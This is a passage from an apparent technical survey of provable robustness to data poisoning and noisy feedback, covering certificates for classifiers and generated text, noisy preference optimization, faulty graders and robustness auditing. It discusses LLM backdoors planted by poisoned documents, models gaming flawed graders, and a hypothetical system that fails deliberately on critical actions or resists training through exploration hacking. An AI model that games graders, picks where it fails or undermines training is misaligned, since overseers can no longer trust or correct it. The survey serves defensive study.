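A second way to limit the influence of individual examples is to add randomness to training. Differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect personal data, limits how much one record can change the probabilities of a random algorithm's results. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. With λ for the privacy loss, an algorithm M is private if, for any datasets A and B that differ in one record and any set of results S,

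Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^λ · Pr[M(B) ∈ S] + δ.

If δ is zero, k changes can multiply a probability by at most e^(kλ). Suppose a private training procedure for two classes produces a model that answers "faulty" in 99 percent of runs. The other answer has a probability of 1 percent, which stays below one half as long as e^(kλ) is less than 50. The prediction is then certified against up to 39 changes if λ is 0.1, but only three if λ is 1. A smaller λ requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

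Randomized smoothing uses similar reasoning. In 2020, Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to labels by averaging a classifier's predictions over random changes to the training set, in which each label flips with a fixed probability. With two classes and a flip probability of 40 percent, altering one label changes the probability of any noisy dataset by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The calculation above, with e^λ = 1.5, then certifies a 99 percent majority against nine altered labels. Sharper calculations certify more. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified predictions on CIFAR-10 against up to 175 label changes, compared with 392 for partition aggregation, but they needed only linear classifiers on learned features and could compute the average without training many models.

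Smoothing is less effective against changes to the images themselves. Levine and Feizi describe a method by Maurice Weber and colleagues that adds random noise to all the training images. For 13,007 handwritten digits, its largest certificate covered a total distortion equivalent to two pixels. Other methods train on many random subsets of the data. Against 10 changes to the CIFAR-10 training data, their certified accuracy was below 40 percent, and each set of certificates had a 0.1 percent chance of error. Wang and colleagues point out that this risk accumulates as a deployed model receives more inputs.

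### Bounds on the whole training run

Sosnin and colleagues certify a single model instead of a vote. Their method follows ordinary gradient training but records a range for each parameter, wide enough to include every value that the allowed changes to the data could produce. For example, if a weight starts at 0.50 and its first update lies between −0.02 and 0.03 whatever the adversary does, the weight is between 0.48 and 0.53 after one step. The next gradient depends on both the data and the weight, so its range has to allow for changes in both. If every combination of final parameters within the ranges gives the same answer for an input, that answer is certified.

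This method can cover small changes to many examples as well as arbitrary changes to a few. The user needs only one model at prediction time, and the same ranges apply to any new input. But the ranges tend to grow quickly, partly because the calculation assumes the worst change separately for each parameter and each step, while a real attacker has to choose one dataset. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become useless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and that researchers had tested them only on small networks.

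Integer programming can give tighter ranges by tracking which changes are possible together. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method of this kind that is both sound and complete for ordinary training. It never certifies a prediction that an attacker could change (soundness), and it certifies every prediction that no attacker could change (completeness). Computing time limits such methods. An earlier exact method for label changes, by Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam and colleagues, was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

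### Certificates for generated text

Text is harder to certify than a class label, because a model writes one token at a time and each token affects all the later ones. A certificate for the tenth token is worthless if an attacker can change the second. Many changes are also harmless, such as a different opening word with the same meaning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore define two properties:

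- Stability means that k changes to the training data cannot alter any token in the certified part of the answer.
- Validity means that k changes cannot make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

They fine-tune copies of a language model on separate parts of the data and let the copies vote on each token. For stability, the certificate is the same as for images. For validity, their algorithm calculates how many votes an attacker must move to make the harmful token win. In the example with 160 and 70 votes, suppose the harmful token has no votes. Moving 45 votes can be enough to change the answer, but making the harmful token win takes at least 80, all from the leading token.

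Forcing a longer phrase takes at least as many changes as forcing its most difficult token, since the attacker has to produce every token in it. Ghitu and Wicker use the easiest token, so their certificates for phrases are safe but smaller than they could be. Validity also depends on a list of what counts as harmful, and an attacker might convey the same meaning in words that are not on the list.

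The list is easier to write for an agent that calls software tools, because every other valid call can count as harmful. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to produce a different valid call. This is close to the maximum that a vote among 500 models can certify.

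The vote chose the correct tool in 67 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning, but a certificate can protect a wrong call too. Running the 500 copies one after another took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, though with enough processors they could all run at the same time. Training only the last three layers made the sequential run up to 5.9 times faster, because the copies could share the rest of the computation, but it lowered accuracy to 54 percent and the median certificate to 163.

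In a second set of experiments, Ghitu and Wicker trained models on human preferences between pairs of answers, one helpful but possibly unsafe and the other harmless. They divided the data into only 20 parts, so no certificate could cover more than about ten changes. The table's stability results use a run-off, in which the sub-models vote again between the two leading tokens. The validity results are the average number of tokens over which the certificate rules out a specified unsafe answer.

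| Model | First token stable, 9 changes | Stable tokens, 1 change | Stable tokens, 9 changes | Validity in tokens, 1 change | Validity in tokens, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% | 8.1 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 42% | 8.3 | 0.8 | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 54% | 8.0 | 1.3 | 25.4 | 8.6 |

Only about eight tokens of a typical answer, less than a sentence, can be certified as stable against even one change to the data. Voting on whole phrases would be faster because the copies of the model would not have to wait for each other after every token, but the copies often word the same answer differently, which splits the vote.

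Ghitu and Wicker obtained larger figures by certifying 100 prompts together, because an attacker who must change many answers with the same poisoned examples can succeed on only some of them. With nine changes, validity extended over 21 to 23 tokens on average. The joint certificate guarantees what share of the prompts survive, but not which ones, so it offers little to a user worried about one answer. In practice, voting also blocked a known attack more often than the certificates guarantee, reducing its success rate from as much as 49 percent to below 6 percent.

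All these certificates assume that the pretrained model is clean. The copies are all fine-tuned from it, so if it contains a backdoor, they may all vote for the attacker's answer, and the certificate would be large.

### The distance to web-scale data

Certifying the pretraining data as well would require a vote among separately pretrained models. A vote can certify at most about half as many changes as there are sub-models, so protecting against 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to plant a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model, would take more than 500 sub-models. That model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting them among 500 sub-models would give each one 520 million tokens, which is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

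Attackers may also control far more than 250 documents. In a collection of a billion pages, one page in a million is 1,000 pages, and a certificate for that many would take more than 2,000 sub-models. The 0.5 percent that Ghitu and Wicker certified for tool use does not carry over to such a collection, because it would mean five million pages and ten million sub-models. A developer could cover more poisoned pages with the same number of sub-models by assigning all pages from one website to the same sub-model, so that the certificate counts websites instead of pages. Each sub-model would still have to learn the language from a small fraction of the text.

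## Do the guarantees cover flawed human feedback?

A model pretrained on clean text can still learn bad behavior from the people and programs that judge its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and the language model then trains to write answers with high scores. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

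σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and r is the score.

A difference of 2.2 in score, for example, means 90 percent of people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model's own probabilities to the comparisons. In both methods, a parameter β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. Ideally, each answer's new probability is its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

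When answers can be right or wrong, a program often replaces the annotators. It compares the model's answer with an answer key, runs tests on the model's code, or uses another language model to grade the answer.

Comparisons and a grader's pass/fail judgments are both labels with two possible values, so they can be wrong in the ways that earlier sections describe. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that noise affects more than 25 percent of the comparisons in popular datasets.

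### Comparisons flipped at random

Suppose 90 percent of people prefer answer a, and careless clicks flip each recorded comparison with probability η = 20 percent. Answer a then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of the recorded comparisons. It still has the majority, but the estimated difference in score falls from 2.2 to about 1.05, so training changes the model less than it should.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, removed this bias with the loss correction from the section on wrong labels. If L(a, b) is the DPO loss for a record in which a beats b, their method minimizes

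[(1 − η)L(a, b) − ηL(b, a)] / (1 − 2η).

In the example this recovers the original preference, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 is 90 percent. For a theorem they assume a log-linear policy, in which a weighted sum of d fixed features determines how likely the model is to give each answer. If the answers in the data vary enough in every direction of these features, the trained model's average reward falls short of the best by at most order

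√(d/n) / (1 − 2η)

for n comparisons, leaving out factors for β, the size of the rewards and the variety of the data. Noise therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1/(1 − 2η)², as in classification. The method needs to know η, which in practice means trying several values.

In one test, they trained a small language model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40 percent of them flipped. On a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean data. The task was fairly easy because they had removed pairs of reviews with similar scores.

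For data with less variety, the 2024 bound shrank only as n^(−1/4), but Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) proved in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that the same corrected loss achieves n^(−1/2). Im and Li showed that ordinary training needs no correction if the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example form tight, well-separated clusters. The error then stays near zero until η approaches one half. With looser clusters, the number of comparisons needed again grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Their theorem covers only a limited number of training steps and choices between single tokens, but full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

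People probably do not make mistakes at a constant rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip depend on the two answers and estimates it with an additional network. This again requires assumptions about the form of the noise.

### Deliberate flips and the need for coverage

Zhou and colleagues also consider agnostic noise, where an adversary chooses which comparisons to relabel, up to a share η of them. The loss in reward then no longer shrinks to zero as n grows. It stays at order √η in general and at order η/ξ under uniform coverage, where ξ is the smallest variance, in any direction, of the feature differences between answers.

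Coverage matters because an adversary can concentrate on topics that are rare in the data. If 2 percent of the comparisons concern medical advice, an adversary who can corrupt 1 percent of all comparisons (η = 0.01) can flip half of the medical labels, which then contain no information about which medical answers are better.

The √η bound requires the data to cover less for RLHF than for DPO. A cautious version of RLHF scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, so the data only have to cover the kind of answers a good policy would give. DPO lacks this safeguard, and its bound requires data that cover every policy in the class. *SquareχPO* (2025) changes the DPO loss so that covering one good policy is enough, and its guarantee extends beyond linear models.

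An earlier analysis, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024), assumes the adversary can rewrite the answers as well as the labels. Its method fits the reward model without the fraction η of comparisons that fit it worst. The remaining loss is almost proportional to η under uniform coverage, and of order √η or η^(1/4) under two weaker assumptions. Zhou and colleagues found that an error in the proof for uniform coverage had hidden a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The July 2026 version of the paper has an exponential factor in that bound.

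This factor makes the guarantees very weak for language models. It is about 150 if scores can differ by up to 5. With features of length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, and d is 4,096 for the Llama models that Im and Li used. The bound under uniform coverage is then at least 600,000η, even if the unstated constant is 1. No policy can be more than 5 worse than the best, so the bound is informative only if fewer than about eight comparisons in a million are wrong.

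Correcting for honest mistakes can also magnify the effect of deliberate ones. If a quarter of the labels flip at random and an adversary then alters the result, the correction doubles the adversary's contribution to the bound. This doubling doesn't occur if the adversary acts before the random flips.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose deleting the comparisons an adversary would most like to flip. In a log-linear model, a flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, so the defender can compute before training how much damage each flip could do. If the adversary can make K flips, the method deletes the K most dangerous comparisons. Yang and colleagues bound how far the result can be from ordinary DPO on clean data. However, their explicit bound on the gradient error includes the combined influence of the K deleted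 comparisons. Even without a defense, K flips could not shift the gradient by more than that, so this worst-case bound does not show that deletion helps. In their experiments, deletion helped most when the flips were concentrated on the dangerous comparisons.

### Graders that make mistakes

In reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, the model usually writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Let ρ₊ be the probability that a wrong answer passes and ρ₋ the probability that a right one fails. The expected grade is

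ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong).

Subtracting the group's average removes the first term and leaves the difference between right and wrong answers, multiplied by J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors slow learning if J is positive, stop it if J is zero, and push it in the wrong direction if J is negative.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders. For *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short programming problems. The table combines results from both papers, and scores are comparable only within a row.

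| Task | Errors during training | Score (%) | Score with a correct grader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | All grades flipped for 40% of questions | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Programming | All grades flipped for 10% of groups | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| Programming | Grades flipped for 10% of single answers | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| Programming, smaller model | J = 0.3, mostly false failures | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Programming, smaller model | J = 0.3, mostly false passes | 14.6 | 20.8 |
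| Arithmetic | False passes triggered by the word "python" | 0.6 | 85.6 |

Plesner and colleagues flipped the grades for up to half of the groups. Average performance dropped by no more than one percentage point at rates up to 20 percent, by about two points at 30 percent, and substantially at 40 percent. Because each setting had only three to six runs, the true drop at 20 percent could be almost three points. Tolerance also depends on the model. In the study behind the first row, a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent of the questions had flipped grades.

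Reversing the grades of a whole group of answers does less harm than reversing the grades of single answers. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing every grade marks them all equally wrong, and the model learns nothing from the group. Reversing only one grade makes a right answer look worse than the other seven, so training discourages it.

False passes do more harm than false failures at the same J. To see why this is plausible, suppose a model answers 1 percent of hard questions correctly. If the grader fails a tenth of the right answers but passes no wrong ones, every answer that passes is right. If it instead passes all the right answers and a tenth of the wrong ones, only about 9 percent of the passing answers are right. The average signal is the same in both cases, but the second has far more noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, graders that match answers against a key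 mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

Wrong answer keys are a different kind of error because they stay the same each time the question comes up. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a wrong key only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Otherwise every attempt is marked wrong and the model learns nothing from the question. Experimenters therefore use the model's own common mistakes as wrong keys. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), replacing up to 30 percent of the keys with such mistakes made little difference in most settings. Qwen models tolerated 70 percent in mathematics and science, while a Llama model's performance declined at 50 percent.

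*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier reports that models improve greatly even when all the answer keys are wrong, because some of those keys were correct. In its tests on five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Even the larger drop is modest, possibly because scores on older benchmarks reflect what a model already knew. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that gained 21.4 points from random grades and 29.1 from correct ones. It could reconstruct many of the test questions from their opening words.

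The arithmetic result in the table comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which planted specific faults in a grader. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the grader passed wrong answers that contained a certain word, the model could learn to use the word instead of solving the problem. The harm depended on how often the model used the word at the start and how reliably the word earned a pass, and J measures neither. Real judges have such faults too. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which 94 percent of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

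No bound exists for errors of this kind. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of such errors the largest gap in the field. Methods that correct for known error rates assume that errors do not depend on the wording of the answer, and nobody has tested these methods against errors that a model learns to exploit.

### When annotators share a preference

Human judges can have a similar fault. Suppose the longer of two answers is better in 80 percent of pairs, because it leaves less out, but annotators choose the longer one 90 percent of the time whether or not it is better. They mislabel 10 percent of the pairs in which the longer answer is better and 90 percent of the others, so 8 + 18 = 26 percent of all pairs are mislabeled. A rule that always favors the better answer agrees with only 74 percent of the labels, while one that always favors the longer answer agrees with 90 percent, so ERM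 selects the rule that favors the longer answer.

As with the income survey, more data only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. The table shows what a learner would typically infer about pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

| Comparisons of such pairs | Estimated share of people who prefer the worse answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 84% to 96% |
| 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |
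| 1,000,000 | 89.94% to 90.06% |

Loss correction makes the problem worse. Given the true average flip rate of 26 percent, it adjusts the 90 percent to (0.90 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.52), or 133 percent. No probability can be that high, so optimizing the corrected objective raises the longer answer's score without limit.

Training on the scores then amplifies the preference. A 90 percent preference corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and with β = 0.5 the ideal policy squares those odds. If the model was originally equally likely to write a good short answer and a worse long one, it will write the long one 98.8 percent of the time after training. The model may also learn to pad its answers. The share of pairs in which the longer answer is better would then no longer be 80 percent, and a bound on errors for the original pairs would not apply to the new ones.

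No algorithm can correct this from the comparisons alone, because people who truly valued length would produce the same data. The learner needs outside information, such as expert verdicts on some pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has suggested another approach for debate, a training method in which AI systems argue for and against an answer in front of a judge. The designer assumes that human judges are wrong on some unknown share η of questions. The procedure checks whether errors on some set of questions of that size could reverse the final answer, and reports uncertainty if they could. This approach still requires an upper limit on how often people are wrong.

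### Learning from a weaker supervisor

As models improve, they will increasingly know more than their supervisors. Researchers imitate this situation by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels to see whether the student outperforms its teacher. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks when the loss encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. Ordinary training on weak labels worked much less well for predicting human preferences, closing only about a tenth of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels.

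Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved in 2024 when such a gain must occur. Let D(f, g) be the average squared difference between two functions. Suppose that the functions the student can learn include the truth and form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. If the student fits the teacher's labels as closely as it can, then

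D(student, truth) ≤ D(teacher, truth) − D(student, teacher).

The student is the point in the set nearest to the teacher, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student differs from the teacher by 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.05.

A student therefore improves on its teacher when it cannot imitate the teacher's mistakes. If it can represent the rule "longer is better", it can copy a teacher who follows that rule, and the theorem guarantees no improvement. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and its convexity condition holds when training a final layer on fixed features but not when training a whole neural network.

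Recent experiments with weak graders show that a model's improvement depends heavily on the grader's quality. Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 70.4 percent. A 30-billion-parameter judge raised it to 87.1 percent, and the real tests raised it to 90.0 percent. They used each judge in only one training run. In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it.

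No general bound covers the full training of a language model on a weaker one's labels. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes experimental and theoretical questions about when such methods work, how large the remaining errors are and whether an adversary could exploit them.

### Who decides where the failures fall

Even a good bound on the error rate might not be enough for a highly capable system. UK AISI hopes to prove that training with enough resources, such as good human data and computing time, produces a system that is honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Learning theory usually treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, the system can choose the cases in which it fails.

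Suppose a system takes a million actions a year, ten of which could cause a disaster, and ε is 0.1 percent. The guarantee allows about 1,000 failures. If the failures are random, the chance that any of the ten critical actions fails is about 1 percent. But a system that recognizes the critical actions could fail on all ten, behave perfectly on the other 999,990, and still have an error rate 100 times lower than the guarantee allows. The average bounds in the section on large language models have the same weakness, but there an outside attacker has to supply a trigger.

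A system might also interfere with the training that the guarantee relies on. Many of these proofs assume that training has converged, and a model could prevent that by deliberately not trying certain behaviors. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and considers it an unsolved problem.

UK AISI responds that such a bound is meant to be only one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under its outline for debate, a developer must defend four claims: that the system learned to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that behavior stays similar after deployment, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. A 1 − ε theorem cannot establish the last claim, which depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Other parts of the argument would have to come from tests of the model's behavior and studies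 of its internal workings.

The last claim is easy to defend for some uses. If serious harm would take 10,000 bad actions, a system limited to 1,000 failures cannot cause it, no matter which actions fail, as long as the limit still holds after deployment. UK AISI suggests bringing other uses closer to this case by averaging over many outputs, so that no single output decides what happens. Where one action is enough to cause a disaster, the developer has to limit what the system can do when it fails, and UK AISI lists how to do this as an open problem.

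## How can a robustness guarantee be checked?

A developer who relies on a proven bound needs to know whether it gives a useful guarantee for their data and system. The proof may contain a mistake, the data may violate its assumptions, or its constants may be so large that the bound is too loose to be informative.

Zhou and colleagues found a proof error that had hidden an exponential factor in a bound for learning from corrupted human preferences. A proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step, can catch such errors, but it can't check whether the theorem describes the user's situation. Constants are easier to check, because arithmetic shows whether a bound exceeds 1, as the one for targeted poisoning often does. Assumptions are the hardest to check, because they concern a distribution that nobody observes.

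### Testing what the learner needs

Many fast algorithms for linear classifiers need inputs that follow a bell curve. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) restates the known result that no finite sample can confirm that they do. The same sample could have come from a finite list of values, and if the list is long enough, the sample will almost never contain a repeated value that would reveal this. When each record consists of 100 on-off settings, it is possible to test whether all combinations are equally likely, but detecting a total variation distance of 0.1 takes about 10^17 records.

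Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, avoided this problem by testing only the properties that the learner uses. In their framework, testable learning, the algorithm either rejects the data or returns a rule, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Soundness: whatever distribution the data come from, the algorithm rarely returns a rule whose error exceeds the best in the class by more than ε.
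- Completeness: if the assumption is true, the algorithm rarely rejects.

Soundness means that the user can rely on an accepted result without trusting the assumption. Completeness excludes algorithms that reject everything.

A small example shows how this works. Rescale the factory's temperatures so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, and let the class contain every rule that calls a machine faulty above some cut-off of 3 or higher. The labels may be wrong in any way. A very simple learner always answers "sound". It differs from the rules in the class only on machines at 3 or above, so its error exceeds the best by at most the share of such machines. At those machines x⁴/81 is at least 1, and elsewhere it is never negative, so

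share of machines at 3 or above ≤ (average of x⁴)/81.

For a bell curve, the average of x⁴, called the fourth moment, is 3, so at most 3.7 percent of values can be at 3 or above. The algorithm therefore computes the sample's fourth moment and rejects the sample if it is much larger than 3. With 10,000 records from a bell curve, the fourth moment typically varies by about 0.1, so a threshold of 3.3 would rarely reject good data. Any sample the algorithm accepts is then guaranteed to have at most 4.1 percent of its values at 3 or above.

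| Readings | Mean | Average of x² | Average of x⁴ | Share at 3 or above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.1% | Accept |
| −√3 for a sixth of machines, √3 for a sixth, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% | Accept |
| 3 for a tenth of machines, −1/3 for the rest | 0 | 1 | 8.1 | 10% | Reject |

Accepting the second dataset is correct because the guarantee holds for it, even though the data look nothing like a bell curve. In the third dataset, always answering "sound" could be wrong about a tenth of the machines, while a cut-off of 3 makes no mistakes. This can be detected from the fourth moment but not from the mean and variance.

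*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, 2022) turned moment matching into a general method. It places each rule between two polynomials, one never above it and one never below it, whose averages on Gaussian inputs are nearly equal. A polynomial's average depends only on the moments of the inputs, so if the data's moments match those of a Gaussian, the two polynomials are also close on average over the data. Fitting a polynomial to the labels then works as well as it would on Gaussian inputs. For linear classifiers with agnostic noise, this takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), about as long as learning without a test.

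Testing can make learning much slower. For monotone functions of d on-off settings, ordinary learning takes time 2^Õ(√d) for a fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any testable learner needs time 2^Ω(d).

A strict test can also reject data because of harmless deviations. For example, a single reading of 20 among 10,000 raises the fourth moment by 16. In *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025), Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms for functions of linear classifiers that also accept data close to the assumed distribution. The algorithms in *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) accept a whole family of input distributions instead of only one.

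### Testing the noise as well

Assumptions about wrong labels are harder to test than assumptions about inputs. Checking directly that every label flips with the same probability would require several labels for each input, and most inputs occur only once. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) presented the first efficient test that avoids this requirement. It covers linear classifiers with a threshold of zero, Gaussian inputs and Massart noise. The algorithm gets a candidate rule from an ordinary learner and checks that no other rule fits the labels noticeably better.

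Suppose that the candidate disagrees with a share m of the labels, and that a rival gives a different answer on a share D of all records and on a share D′ of the records where the candidate disagrees with the label. Then

rival's disagreement − candidate's disagreement = D − 2mD′.

Suppose m is 20 percent and D is 10 percent. Under random noise, the wrong labels are spread like the records as a whole, so D′ is also about 10 percent and the rival does worse by 6 percentage points. But if D′ is 40 percent, the rival does better by 6 points. The algorithm has to rule out this second case for every rival. It divides the inputs into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and compares the moments in each strip with those of Gaussian data. Under Massart noise, wrong labels may be more common in some places than in others, so the algorithm needs an additional test.

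In 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended testable learning to linear classifiers with any threshold. Their algorithm checks that each strip contains the expected share of the records, that its moments match those of the assumed distribution, and that the labels in it support the candidate classifier. The table compares running times with and without a test.

| Massart noise, Gaussian inputs | Learning only | Learning with a test |
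|---|---|---|
| Threshold zero, η_max fixed below one half | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Any threshold, η_max fixed below one half | About d^(log(1/ε)) | d^polylog(1/ε) |
| Threshold zero, flip rates up to one half | d^O(log(1/ε)) · 2^poly(1/ε) | About d^(1/ε²) |

Testing becomes much harder as the noise rate η approaches 1/2. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)², which multiplies the number of records needed under random noise, appears in the exponent of d for testing. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that statistical query algorithms that include a test cannot avoid this growth.

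In the extreme case, every label in the dataset is a coin toss. Learning is then trivial, because every rule is wrong half the time. But certifying that no linear classifier does better takes more than polynomial time under standard assumptions, because no fast algorithm can distinguish such a dataset from certain others that a linear classifier fits noticeably better than chance.

If the test accepts, the rule is nearly the best at predicting the recorded labels, but those labels may still be wrong. No test on the records can detect wrong labels that follow a rule in the class, such as a false cut-off of 84 degrees.

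### Removing records from a finished analysis

A researcher who has finished an analysis can ask how few records would have to be removed to reverse its conclusion. Trying every subset usually takes too long. With 400 records, there are about a billion ways to remove four, and testing them all at one second each would take 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a faster method that calculates how quickly the estimate changes as each record's weight falls, selects the records with the largest effects in the chosen direction, and repeats the analysis without them. If the conclusion changes, the researcher knows that it depends on those records, though a smaller set might also reverse it.

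In a trial of microcredit, or small loans, with 16,561 households in Mexico, the estimated effect of access to loans on business profit was −4.5 units with a standard error of 5.9, which is not statistically significant. Removing one particular household changes the estimate to +0.4. Removing 15 households changes it to +7.0 with a standard error of 2.5, which would count as a significant benefit.

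More data do not necessarily make a result robust to removing a small fraction of the records. Suppose a million values follow a bell curve whose mean is 0.01 standard deviations above zero. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is ten standard errors from zero, but removing the highest third of a percent of the values makes it negative. This happens because the effect is small compared with the variation between records, not because the data are faulty. Broderick and colleagues therefore advise against discarding such results, but say that readers should be less confident that they apply to slightly different populations.

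The shortcut can miss influential sets. Broderick and colleagues prove that it is accurate when the removed share is small enough, but they do not expect the constants to be useful, and the required share can be less than one record. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines whether such methods can miss sets of under 1 percent of the data. One cause of failure is that records can mask each other's influence, so none looks important until the others are removed.

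Proving that no small set exists is harder than finding one. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, still ran into severe computing limits for regressions with three or more variables. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, overcame these limits for datasets with hundreds of variables. They split the effect of removing a set of records into two parts. The first is a sum of one contribution per record, so sorting the records by contribution gives its exact maximum. The second corrects for how the remaining records determine the fit, and they calculate an upper limit for it. The table shows how many removals would reverse the sign of an effect in four of their 14 regressions.

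| Effect | Records | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship on the accuracy of published growth figures | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers on ineligible neighbours, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers on poor households, last period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Medicaid on not being in poor health | 23,361 | 149 | 40 |

The proofs took between 6 seconds and about 9 minutes. They also cover planted records. If at most 28 of the records in the first row were planted, deleting them would not change the sign, so the genuine records support the same conclusion.

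For a regression with a single coefficient of interest, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, can find the most influential set of any size k exactly. Removing a set changes the coefficient by

(sum of wᵢ over the set) / (T − sum of cᵢ over the set),

where wᵢ measures how strongly record i pulls on the coefficient, cᵢ measures how much it helps to determine the slope, and T is the total of all the cᵢ. The algorithm guesses the largest possible value λ of this ratio, picks the k records with the largest wᵢ + λcᵢ, and updates λ. It usually finishes within three rounds. For a million records, finding the best 100,000 to remove took less than 0.2 seconds.

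The method adjusts for other variables once and does not repeat the adjustment after removing records, so its answer is exact only for the adjusted data. In a microcredit trial in Mongolia, it exposed a weakness of greedy search, which removes one record at a time and never puts any back. At one point the best set of records to remove changed abruptly, and greedy search could not switch to the new set.

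### Attacks and certificates

Attacks and certificates limit the possible damage from opposite sides. A successful attack proves that a defence can fail at least that badly, and a certificate proves that it cannot do worse than a stated amount. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated both for defenders who filter out suspicious records and train on the rest. Suppose an attacker adds poisoned records equal to a share η of the clean ones. For any model θ,

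clean loss after the attack ≤ clean loss of θ + η × (largest loss of θ on any record that passes the filter).

This holds because training minimizes the total loss, so the trained model does at least as well as θ on the clean and poisoned records together. For example, if θ has a loss of 0.04 on clean data and at most 0.1 on any record that passes the filter, 30 percent poison cannot raise the trained model's clean loss above 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07. The loss is never smaller than the error rate, so the error rate on clean data is also at most 7 percent. The algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest bound, and the worst records it finds along the way form the attack.

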